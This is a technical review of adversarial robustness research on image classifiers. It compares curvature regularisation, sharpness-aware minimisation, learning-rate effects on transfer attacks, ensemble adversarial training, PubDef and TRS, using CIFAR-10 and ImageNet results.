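A real loss may stop being quadratic within the attacker's budget. But if its curvature has a known limit everywhere, the same reasoning gives a certified radius, a distance within which no perturbation can fool the model. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates such a limit from the individual layers and proposes penalising it during training.

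### Training against curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested their idea with a method called CURE, short for curvature regularisation. It fine-tunes an already trained network to minimise

$$L(x) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hz) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x))\|_2}$$

For each batch of images, the trainer does the following:

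1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image.
2. Move the image a short distance $h$ in the direction $z$.
3. Compute the gradient again.
4. Update the weights to lower both the loss on the original image and the squared difference between the two gradients.

The weight $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The trainer could use random directions instead of $z$, but only a few eigenvalues are large, so most random directions would have little overlap with the directions of high curvature. Each CURE update needs two gradient computations, compared with about ten for a strong form of adversarial training.

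The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Training | PGD, ResNet-18 | PGD, WideResNet | No attack, ResNet-18 | No attack, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| CURE | 36.3% | 41.4% | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Adversarial | 43.7% | 45.8% | 79.4% | 87.3% |

CURE recovered most of the robustness of adversarial training without training on adversarial examples, though ordinary accuracy fell by 12 to 14 points. Gradient masking doesn't seem to explain the result. On the WideResNet, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy only to 41.1%, and the gradient-free SPSA attack lowered it to 44.5%.

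These results date from 2018, before AutoAttack existed. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, notes that attacks with similar success rates can break different images, so the full suite would probably push CURE's accuracy below 41.1%. Adversarial training has also improved. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025), a newer adversarially trained model kept about 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against Square, AutoAttack's query attack, at the same perturbation budget. That is 23 points more than CURE kept against SPSA, but the comparison is rough because Square had only 500 queries per image and may have been the weaker attack.

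### Smaller gradients or lower curvature?

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature is a driving cause of the robustness gained from adversarial training. CURE is better evidence for this than a correlation, because they changed the training and observed the result. But CURE's penalty measures the difference between two gradients without dividing by their size, so a network can lower it by making all its gradients smaller, which would also make the network harder to fool.

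Srinivas and colleagues came closer to separating the two effects. They replaced the ReLU activations in a ResNet-18 with a smooth function that can bend more or less sharply, and penalised sharp bends. They also limited how much each layer could amplify a change in its input. They trained other networks with a penalty on the size of the input gradient, and others with both methods. All four versions classified about 77% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images correctly. The table shows their accuracy under PGD at Euclidean budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

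| Network | No gradient penalty, 0.1 | No gradient penalty, 0.2 | Gradient penalty, 0.1 | Gradient penalty, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.6% | 16.1% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| Low-curvature | 39.7% | 17.7% | 63.4% | 42.7% |

Without a gradient penalty, the low-curvature design cut normalised curvature from 271 to 70 but raised accuracy by only about two points. Combining a smooth activation with a penalty on large weights also gave a normalised curvature of 70, with 38.0% accuracy at the smaller budget. The gradient penalty added more than 20 points in every comparison. It also reduced normalised curvature to 89, but results from the other networks show that a reduction of this size has little effect on accuracy by itself.

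Srinivas and colleagues also trained a network with CURE. Its gradients had the same average length as the gradient-penalty network's. The CURE network's normalised curvature was higher (116), but its accuracy at the smaller budget was almost the same, at 61.3%. In this experiment, smaller gradients could account for most of CURE's protection.

A stronger white-box attack, the targeted version of PGD from AutoAttack, gave similar results. Accuracy was 22.1% for the ordinary network, 23.7% for the low-curvature one, 50.3% with the gradient penalty and 52.5% with both. Adversarial training reached 55.2%.

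Once the gradient penalty had made the gradients small, curvature mattered more at the larger budget. The low-curvature design added 2.3 points at a budget of 0.1 and 4.6 points at 0.2. Such an increase is expected in theory, because the curvature term in the loss grows with the square of the perturbation's length. Both budgets are tiny compared with the one used to test CURE. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR image alters each value by less than half of 1/255. Changing every value by 8/255, as CURE's test budget allows, gives a length of about 1.7, so curvature could matter much more there.

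The experiment shows that lowering curvature alone has little effect on robustness at small budgets. Researchers could settle what happens at 8/255 by training networks with equally long gradients but different normalised curvature and running AutoAttack on all of them.

Srinivas and colleagues go further and call low curvature necessary for robustness. Their theorem gives an upper limit on how much the loss can change, and the limit is small when both the gradient and the curvature are small. This makes the combination sufficient to keep the change small, but it doesn't rule out robust models with high curvature.

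### Correlations from other kinds of curvature

Other papers link robustness to different kinds of curvature. In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) measured the path that successive video frames trace through a network's internal representation. They defined curvature as the average angle between one step and the next, so a network can have a straight path even if its loss is sharply curved. Adversarially trained classifiers had straighter paths than ordinary ones, and among robust CIFAR-trained ResNet-50s, those with straighter paths tended to be more accurate under attack. Models designed to cope with blurred or noisy images did not have similarly straightened paths. These correlations don't show that straighter paths cause robustness, because adversarial training could produce the two separately.

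Two papers use Hessians but don't measure the curvature relevant to this argument. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) uses the input Hessian to limit how much a small perturbation can change an explanation of the model's output, but an explanation can stay stable even when the model's accuracy under attack is poor. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) measures the Hessian with respect to the weights.

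*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) provides more direct evidence because it changes the activation function. It reports that low-curvature activations largely prevented robust overfitting, in which a model's robustness on new images declines as adversarial training continues. But the models were already training on adversarial examples, so the result doesn't show that smoothness can replace adversarial training.

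### SAM as a defence

Some owners already train with SAM, which reduces weight sharpness, because it improves ordinary accuracy. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that SAM also makes models harder to attack. These are their results for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, with the strongest SAM setting in that comparison:

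| Training | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, Euclidean 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.5% | 37.9% | 31.7% |
| SAM | 94.7% | 56.4% | 51.8% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.5% |

SAM added about 20 points of accuracy under both attacks without lowering ordinary accuracy. However, a perturbation of 1/255 is only an eighth of the 8/255 that RobustBench allows for CIFAR-10. Standard networks lose nearly all their accuracy well before that limit, and networks trained with SAM would probably lose theirs by that point too.

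The benefit also varied with the architecture. In a comparison that apparently used a milder SAM setting, accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 11.9 points for the small ResNet, 2.4 for a WideResNet and 2.9 for a vision transformer. The size of the benefit also depends on the baseline. The paper's headline result on CIFAR-100 is an increase from 3.4% to 25.4% under AutoAttack, but the 3.4% comes from a model trained with the optimiser Adam. A model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, the other common optimiser, reached 11.4%.

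Light adversarial training made models more robust than SAM did, but slightly less accurate on unaltered images. A CIFAR-100 model trained on perturbations of only 1/255 kept 58.6% accuracy under AutoAttack and classified 72.1% of unaltered images correctly. The most robust SAM model in that comparison had 30.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.8% on unaltered images.

Zhang, He and colleagues explain SAM's effect with a single layer that multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. The layer's output changes by $W\delta$ when the input changes by $\delta$, and by $\Delta x$ when the weights change by $\Delta$. If training with SAM makes later layers tolerate output changes caused by the weights, they may also tolerate those caused by the input.

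Zhang, He and colleagues also analyse a simple linear classifier with one robust feature and many weak ones that an attacker can easily reverse. Let $\eta$ be the average strength of a weak feature. Adversarial training with budget $\varepsilon$ multiplies the relative weight on the robust feature by $\eta/(\eta-\varepsilon)$. SAM with a small weight change of size $\rho$ multiplies it by about $1+\tfrac{2}{3}\rho^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, adversarial training doubles the relative weight, while SAM with $\rho = 0.3$ raises it by 6%. So even this theory predicts that SAM will give much less robustness than adversarial training. They acknowledge that the analysis doesn't carry over directly to deep networks.

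SAM's success is weak evidence about input curvature, which SAM lowered only slightly and unreliably in the surrogates that Zhang, Hu and colleagues measured.

### Learning rates and opposite effects

Zimmer and Karame changed a target's smoothness by varying ordinary training settings, mainly the learning rate, rather than by adding a penalty. The learning rate controls the size of each weight update, and when updates are large, training can't settle in a narrow valley of the loss. For a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}sw^2$ with one weight $w$ and curvature $s$, an update with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta s$, so training converges only if $s$ is less than $2/\eta$. That limit is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 20,000 for a rate of 0.0001.

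This concerns curvature in the weights, so Zimmer and Karame also measured input curvature on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that it rose as the learning rate fell. They then attacked each target with perturbations of up to 8/255, using a transferred attack and a query attack. The transferred attack used ten surrogates with various architectures and searched for a flat maximum. The query attack was Square with 500 queries. The table shows their results for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their formula for accuracy under attack counts the images whose prediction stays the same.

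| Learning rate | No attack | Transferred attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.004 | 92% | 5% | 21% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under the transferred attack by 48 points and lowered it under the query attack by 13 points. On ImageNet, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 likewise raised accuracy under the transferred attack, from 11% to 20%, and lowered it under the query attack, from 34% to 12%. But the model's ordinary accuracy also fell from 69% to 47%, a loss more than twice as large as the gain under the transferred attack.

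The effect on query attacks is less certain than the effect on transfer. The paper includes the default settings in four comparisons, and their accuracy under the query attack ranges from 26% to 34%, so differences of a few points may be noise.

Other settings had mixed effects on a single model. Increasing the batch size from 128 images to 2,048, which also tends to give a less smooth model, raised accuracy under transfer attacks from 0% to 27%. Reducing weight decay, the penalty on large weights, raised it to as much as 41%. Reducing momentum had no effect. The largest improvement Zimmer and Karame report, 64 points, comes from an ensemble.

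None of these changes shows that any model became robust in the formal sense. With a learning rate of 0.0001, accuracy under the query attack was only 13%, so robust accuracy can't be above about 13%, whatever the accuracy under the transferred attack. With a rate of 0.1, accuracy was 26% under the query attack but almost zero under the transferred attack, so robust accuracy is near zero. An owner who tested the first model only with the transferred attack, or the second only with the query attack, would greatly overestimate its robustness.

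### Why a smooth target might be easier to reach from a surrogate

Zimmer and Karame support their claim about transfer with an upper bound on the probability that an attack fools both models. The target's contribution to this bound is

$$\frac{\xi_t}{\ell_t - \varepsilon B_t\Big(1+\sqrt{(1+S)/2}\Big) - \sigma_t\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_t$ is the target's average loss on ordinary data, $\ell_t$ is its lowest loss when the label is wrong, $B_t$ is the largest size of its gradient, $\sigma_t$ is its largest input curvature, and $S$ is the highest gradient similarity between the models. With everything else fixed, a larger $\sigma_t$ makes the denominator smaller and the bound larger, although Zimmer and Karame state that the bound falls when $\sigma_t$ rises. A less smooth target can have a lower bound only if gradient similarity, or another term, changes enough to compensate.

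In their measurements, the median cosine similarity between the gradients of a surrogate trained at a learning rate of 0.1 and those of targets trained at high rates was about 0.25. It approached zero as the target's learning rate fell, possibly because a less smooth model's gradient has a large component that changes over short distances and is specific to that model, so the surrogate's gradient wouldn't contain it.

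A simple example shows how this could make a smooth target safer from white-box attacks while bringing its gradient closer to the surrogate's. Suppose the surrogate's gradient is $(1, 1, 0)$, the target's is $(1, 0, b)$, and the attacker takes a step of length 1. The gradients share the first component, and each has one component that the other lacks.

| Target | Gradient similarity | Loss increase, white-box step | Loss increase, transferred step |
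|---|---|---|---|
| Less smooth, $b = 3$ | 0.22 | 3.16 | 0.71 |
| Smoother, $b = 1$ | 0.50 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

Smoothing more than halves the damage from the white-box step and more than doubles the gradient similarity, but the transferred step does the same damage as before. Higher similarity alone therefore doesn't make a target more vulnerable to transfer. The target becomes more vulnerable only if the shared component of the gradient grows or if a smaller rise in loss is enough to cause a mistake. The large differences in Zimmer and Karame's results suggest that the learning rate affected more than just the part of the gradient specific to the target.

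Adversarially trained models also show that smooth targets aren't necessarily vulnerable to transfer. In Zimmer and Karame's comparison, the adversarially trained model kept about 69% accuracy under the transferred attack, while the best compromise they found by tuning a single model's settings kept 51%. The two models had nearly the same ordinary accuracy (86% and 87%, respectively). Against the query attack, the adversarially trained model was ahead by 38 points. Its advantage fits the results of Srinivas and colleagues, in which adversarial training gave the smallest gradients and much lower curvature.

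The low transfer rates may also have a simpler explanation, which is that the surrogates and target were trained differently. All ten of Zimmer and Karame's surrogates used the default training settings, so a target with a very low learning rate differed from them in its training as well as its smoothness. Attackers might regain much of their success by training surrogates at the same low rate, just as robust surrogates help against robust targets. But two less smooth models might have little in common even when their training matches, and an attack on such a surrogate could easily end on a narrow peak. Training surrogates and targets at both high and low learning rates and testing every pairing would show which explanation is right. If matched surrogates restored the attack's success, the low learning rate would protect a model only while attackers didn't know about it.

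## Training targets to resist transferred attacks

A low learning rate can make a target harder to fool with transferred attacks, but only as a side effect. An owner can also train for this resistance directly by generating transferred attacks and training the target to classify them correctly. New attacks can therefore also supply training data. By definition, a target that is robust to white-box attacks also resists transferred ones, but the reverse doesn't necessarily hold, so experiments are needed to find out whether training on transferred attacks also protects against white-box ones.

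### Ensemble adversarial training

In 2017, researchers had not yet gotten adversarial training with PGD to work on ImageNet, so they trained on one-step attacks instead. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) points out that a model can lower this training loss either by becoming robust or by making its loss curve so sharply around each image that a single gradient step goes in a useless direction.

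An Inception-v3 trained this way took the second route. At a budget of 16/256, it kept 73.4% accuracy under a white-box one-step attack, but only 35.2% when the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient. Two ordinary gradient steps were less effective, leaving 41.7%. The model's gradient was longer on average than an undefended Inception-v3's, so it hadn't vanished, but it was less useful to the attacker than a random direction.

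Ensemble adversarial training takes some of the gradients from models that the training can't change. For each batch of images, the trainer does the following:

1. Pick a model $s$ at random from a small set, which contains the model in training and a few finished models with fixed weights.
2. Alter half of the images with a one-step attack on $s$.
3. Update the model in training on both halves of the batch, with the correct labels.

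If both halves count equally, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_s\;\tfrac12\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+L(f_\theta(a_s(x)),y)\Big]$$

where $a_s(x)$ is the image after the attack on $s$. When $s$ is one of the fixed models, $a_s(x)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so the model can't lower its loss by weakening the attack.

The table shows accuracy for four versions of Inception-v3 at 16/256. The last column gives accuracy under the strongest of 20 transferred attacks, built on three undefended models that were not used in training.

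| Training | No attack | White-box, one step | Strongest transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 30.4% | 48.8% |
| One-step adversarial | 78.0% | 73.4% | 59.2% |
| Ensemble, two fixed models | 76.4% | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Ensemble, three fixed models | 75.8% | 56.7% | 66.6% |

The ensemble method raised accuracy under transferred attacks by about seven points over one-step adversarial training, but it did not make models robust to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that stronger white-box attacks, including the one with the random start, did about as much damage as before, leaving accuracy at roughly 35%.

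In the last two rows, adding a third fixed model reduced the share of training attacks built on the model's own gradient from one third to one quarter. Accuracy under transferred attacks rose by 0.6 points, while accuracy under the one-step white-box attack fell by 13.3 points.

### How later attacks revised the result

Tramèr and colleagues also give a theoretical bound on the model's error under a future transferred attack. The bound holds if the model resists the transferred attacks used in training and the new attack isn't much stronger than those attacks on average. The second condition looked reasonable in 2017, when one-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones.

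Iterative attacks have since become much better at transfer. NHTR, for example, fooled networks defended this way on an average of 63.9% of images at 16/255. Its surrogate was an Inception-v3, an architecture also used for one of the fixed models in the defence, so its success probably came from a better attack method rather than an unfamiliar surrogate architecture.

The original tests also relied mainly on undefended surrogates, which Fenaux and colleagues estimate can understate the loss of accuracy by a factor of up to 3.73. Tramèr and colleagues did attack one of their ensemble-trained networks with adversarial examples generated on another and found that it resisted them, but they had only the attacks available in 2017.

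A competition that year provided early evidence that high average accuracy can hide failures against particular attacks. An Inception-ResNet with ensemble adversarial training came first among 70 entries in the opening round, with 95.3% accuracy averaged over all the attacks. The eventual winner, the denoiser that ordinary PGD later reduced to 0% accuracy, also averaged 95.3%, but its accuracy fell to 11.8% under some of the submitted attacks. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly altered images before passing them to the ensemble-trained network.

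### PubDef

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* to defend against attacks transferred from public models. They assume that the owner keeps the weights secret and blocks query attacks by other means, so they don't try to stop white-box attacks. The attacker can download any public model for the task and run any known attack on it but can't train a model, which leaves a finite list of options, each pairing a surrogate with an attack method.

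Sitawarin and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the owner wants high accuracy and the attacker wants low accuracy. In a small version, the attacker chooses one of four public models and runs PGD on it. The owner trains four targets, each against one of those surrogates, and chooses at random which target will classify an image. With the best strategies on both sides, accuracy is 73.0%. But a single target trained against all four surrogates kept between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the surrogate, so the full method trains only one target:

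$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\sum_i \pi_i\,L(f_\theta(a_i(x)),y)\Big]$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the image after the attacker's option $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the weight the owner gives that option. On CIFAR-10, the trainer draws one option at random for each update. All the attacks come from fixed models, so the trainer can compute them once in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 rounds of training take about half as long as ordinary adversarial training.

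No efficient method is known for solving the version of the game with a single, freely trained target, so Sitawarin and colleagues use a rule of thumb to choose which surrogates to train against. They group public models by training method and take one model from each group. For CIFAR-10, the groups are standard training, adversarial training under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, adversarial training under the $\ell_2$ norm, and training against corruptions such as noise and blur.

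The choice of groups made a large difference. With all four, the CIFAR-10 target kept 88.6% accuracy under the strongest transferred attack. Without the standard surrogate it kept 83.4%, and without the corruption-trained one only 56.9%. The strongest attack always came from the group the owner had left out. This fits Fenaux and colleagues' finding that attackers do better when the surrogate's training matches the target's. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised accuracy under transferred attacks by only about one point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about as much.

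### What PubDef gains and gives up

The next table compares PubDef with an undefended model and a leading adversarially trained model of the same architecture. The 264 transferred attacks pair each of 24 public surrogates with each of 11 methods. The query attack, Square, could make 1,000 queries per image.

| Dataset and training | No attack | Strongest transferred attack | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
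| CIFAR-10, standard | 96.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 85.3% | 68.8% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10, PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 8.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 80.4% | 0.0% | 17.9% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 63.0% | 36.2% | 57.6% |
| ImageNet, PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% | 32.3% |

On CIFAR-10, PubDef is 20 points more accurate than the adversarially trained model under transfer attacks, and it loses almost no accuracy on unperturbed images. But white-box PGD with enough steps reduces PubDef's accuracy to 0%, so its robust accuracy is the same as an undefended model's.

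PubDef's lead on ImageNet may be overstated. The 24 surrogates include an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that appears to be the same model used for comparison. If Sitawarin and colleagues didn't exclude it, the 36.2% is a white-box result. That figure is close to the 35.0% that Djilani and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept under AutoAttack. The CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't have this problem.

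The last column shows that query attacks are also a weakness. Sitawarin and colleagues reduced it by adding random noise to each input. With the stronger of two noise levels, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy under the Square attack on CIFAR-10, and the adversarially trained model kept 78.9%. An attacker who knows about the noise could average the outputs over repeated queries, so the defense needs to be tested against an attack designed to handle the noise.

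### Why a finite list is easier to resist

Sitawarin and colleagues trained PubDef on PGD alone, yet it resisted ten other methods and many unfamiliar surrogates. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% under the strongest attack used in training and 88.6% under the strongest of all 264 attacks. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the figures were 70.6% and 63.0%. Training on more varied attacks might have helped on ImageNet, but it could have improved CIFAR-10 accuracy only slightly against these methods.

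Sitawarin and colleagues' explanation is that transferred perturbations occupy a small part of the space open to the attacker. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, while 264 perturbations can span at most 264 independent directions, leaving at least 2,808 that none of them uses. For three images they examined, about 15 directions captured 90% of the variation among perturbations built on adversarially trained surrogates. A target can learn to ignore those directions and remain sensitive to others, which a white-box attacker can find by following the target's own gradient.

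The same explanation suggests that PubDef might fail against a new attack method or a new kind of surrogate, which could produce perturbations in directions that the training didn't cover. The 11 methods don't include RAP, PGN or OPS. The 24 surrogates don't include another model trained with PubDef, which would match the target much more closely than any surrogate tested. The assumed attacker can't train such a model, but could download a published one. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a private surrogate, for instance by having the target label the data, much as Papernot, Jha and colleagues did with MetaMind's service.

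### TRS and the diversity of an ensemble

An owner can also combine several models and average their outputs. If an attack that fools one member rarely fools the others, the ensemble may still give the right answer. In *TRS*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) train the members to reduce this transfer. Zimmer and Karame adapted their transfer bound from *TRS*. The bound falls when the members have dissimilar gradients and a smooth loss.

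Dissimilar gradients alone don't prevent transfer, because they describe the models only at the original image. Suppose the first member's gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the second member's loss is $x_2 + \tfrac12 h x_1^2$, where $x$ is the displacement from the original image. The second member's gradient at the original image is $(0, 1)$, so the similarity is zero. An attacker who follows the first gradient for a distance of 0.5 raises the second loss by $h/8$. With $h = 16$, the rise is 2, four times the rise in the first member's loss if that loss is linear. With $h = 0.4$, which makes the second loss smoother, the rise is only 0.05. Smoothness alone doesn't prevent transfer either, since two identical smooth models share every weakness.

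For two members with losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, TRS therefore adds two penalties:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla_x L_1,\nabla_x L_2)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat x-x\|_\infty\le r}\Big(\|\nabla_{\hat x} L_1\|_2+\|\nabla_{\hat x} L_2\|_2\Big)$$

The trainer averages this over all pairs of members and adds it to their average classification loss. The penalty uses the absolute value because a plain cosine would be lowest when the gradients pointed in opposite directions, which would make the members conflict. The second penalty uses PGD to look for the nearby image $\hat x$ where the gradients are largest. As in TPA, keeping the gradient small throughout a neighbourhood also limits curvature.

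Yang, Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing each part. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks on the whole ensemble. The attack budgets of 0.01 and 0.02 are about 2.6/255 and 5.1/255.

| Penalties | One step, 0.02 | PGD, 0.01 | PGD, 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Similarity, and gradient size at the original image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
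| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

With the similarity penalty alone, the ensemble looks fairly robust to one-step attacks, but PGD defeats it completely at half the budget. The Inception-v3 model trained on one-step adversarial examples showed a similar pattern, and a sharply curved loss is probably the cause here too. Penalising the gradient throughout the neighbourhood of the original image works much better than penalising it only at the image itself.

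TRS gives some white-box robustness, but 15.1% is low for a budget well under the usual 8/255. Diversity offers limited protection when the attacker can see every member. If three members have orthogonal gradients of length 1, a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the sum of those gradients raises each loss by $\varepsilon/\sqrt3$, or 58% of the increase the attacker could achieve against one member alone. Most of the remaining protection has to come from smaller gradients.

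### Different from each other, but not from the attacker's models

Yang, Li and colleagues used ordinary ensembles of three, five and eight models to generate transferred attacks. They made 18 attempts per image and counted the target as fooled if any attempt succeeded. With perturbations of up to 0.06 (about 15/255), the TRS ensemble kept more than 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while every rival ensemble kept less than 6%.

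TRS did much worse in Sitawarin and colleagues' test with 24 public surrogates. It kept 30.1% accuracy under the strongest transferred attack, while DVERGE, which trains each member on attacks built on the others, kept 33.4%. The adversarially trained single model kept 68.8%. Adding adversarial training to TRS raised its accuracy to 66.7%, so diversity gave no visible advantage over adversarial training alone. Sitawarin and colleagues were promoting a rival defence, but the result makes sense because an outside surrogate may resemble several TRS members even though they are trained to differ from one another.

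To check this, Sitawarin and colleagues applied the TRS penalties to one target and a set of fixed public models, so that the target would differ from the attacker's likely surrogates. The target's accuracy under transfer attacks rose to 49.9%. Training directly on attacks from public models, as PubDef does, still worked far better.

### Can an owner gain one without the other?

Training against a narrow class of attacks can also pay off outside transfer. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, consider an attacker who must add the same perturbation to every image. Their training minimises the left side of this inequality, while ordinary adversarial training minimises the right:

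$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}\,L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)$$

If the value on the right is low, the value on the left must be low too, but the reverse isn't true. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their model was 91.8% accurate under universal perturbations, compared with 86.1% for a model trained with PGD. It was also six percentage points more accurate on unaltered images.

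PubDef shows the same asymmetry for transfer. An owner can make a model resist known transferred attacks without making it more robust to white-box attacks, and with little loss of ordinary accuracy. But a model that is robust to white-box attacks at a given budget also resists any transferred attack within that budget, including those nobody has invented yet. PubDef's 88.6% depends on which attacks were tested, so it doesn't guarantee resistance to new ones.
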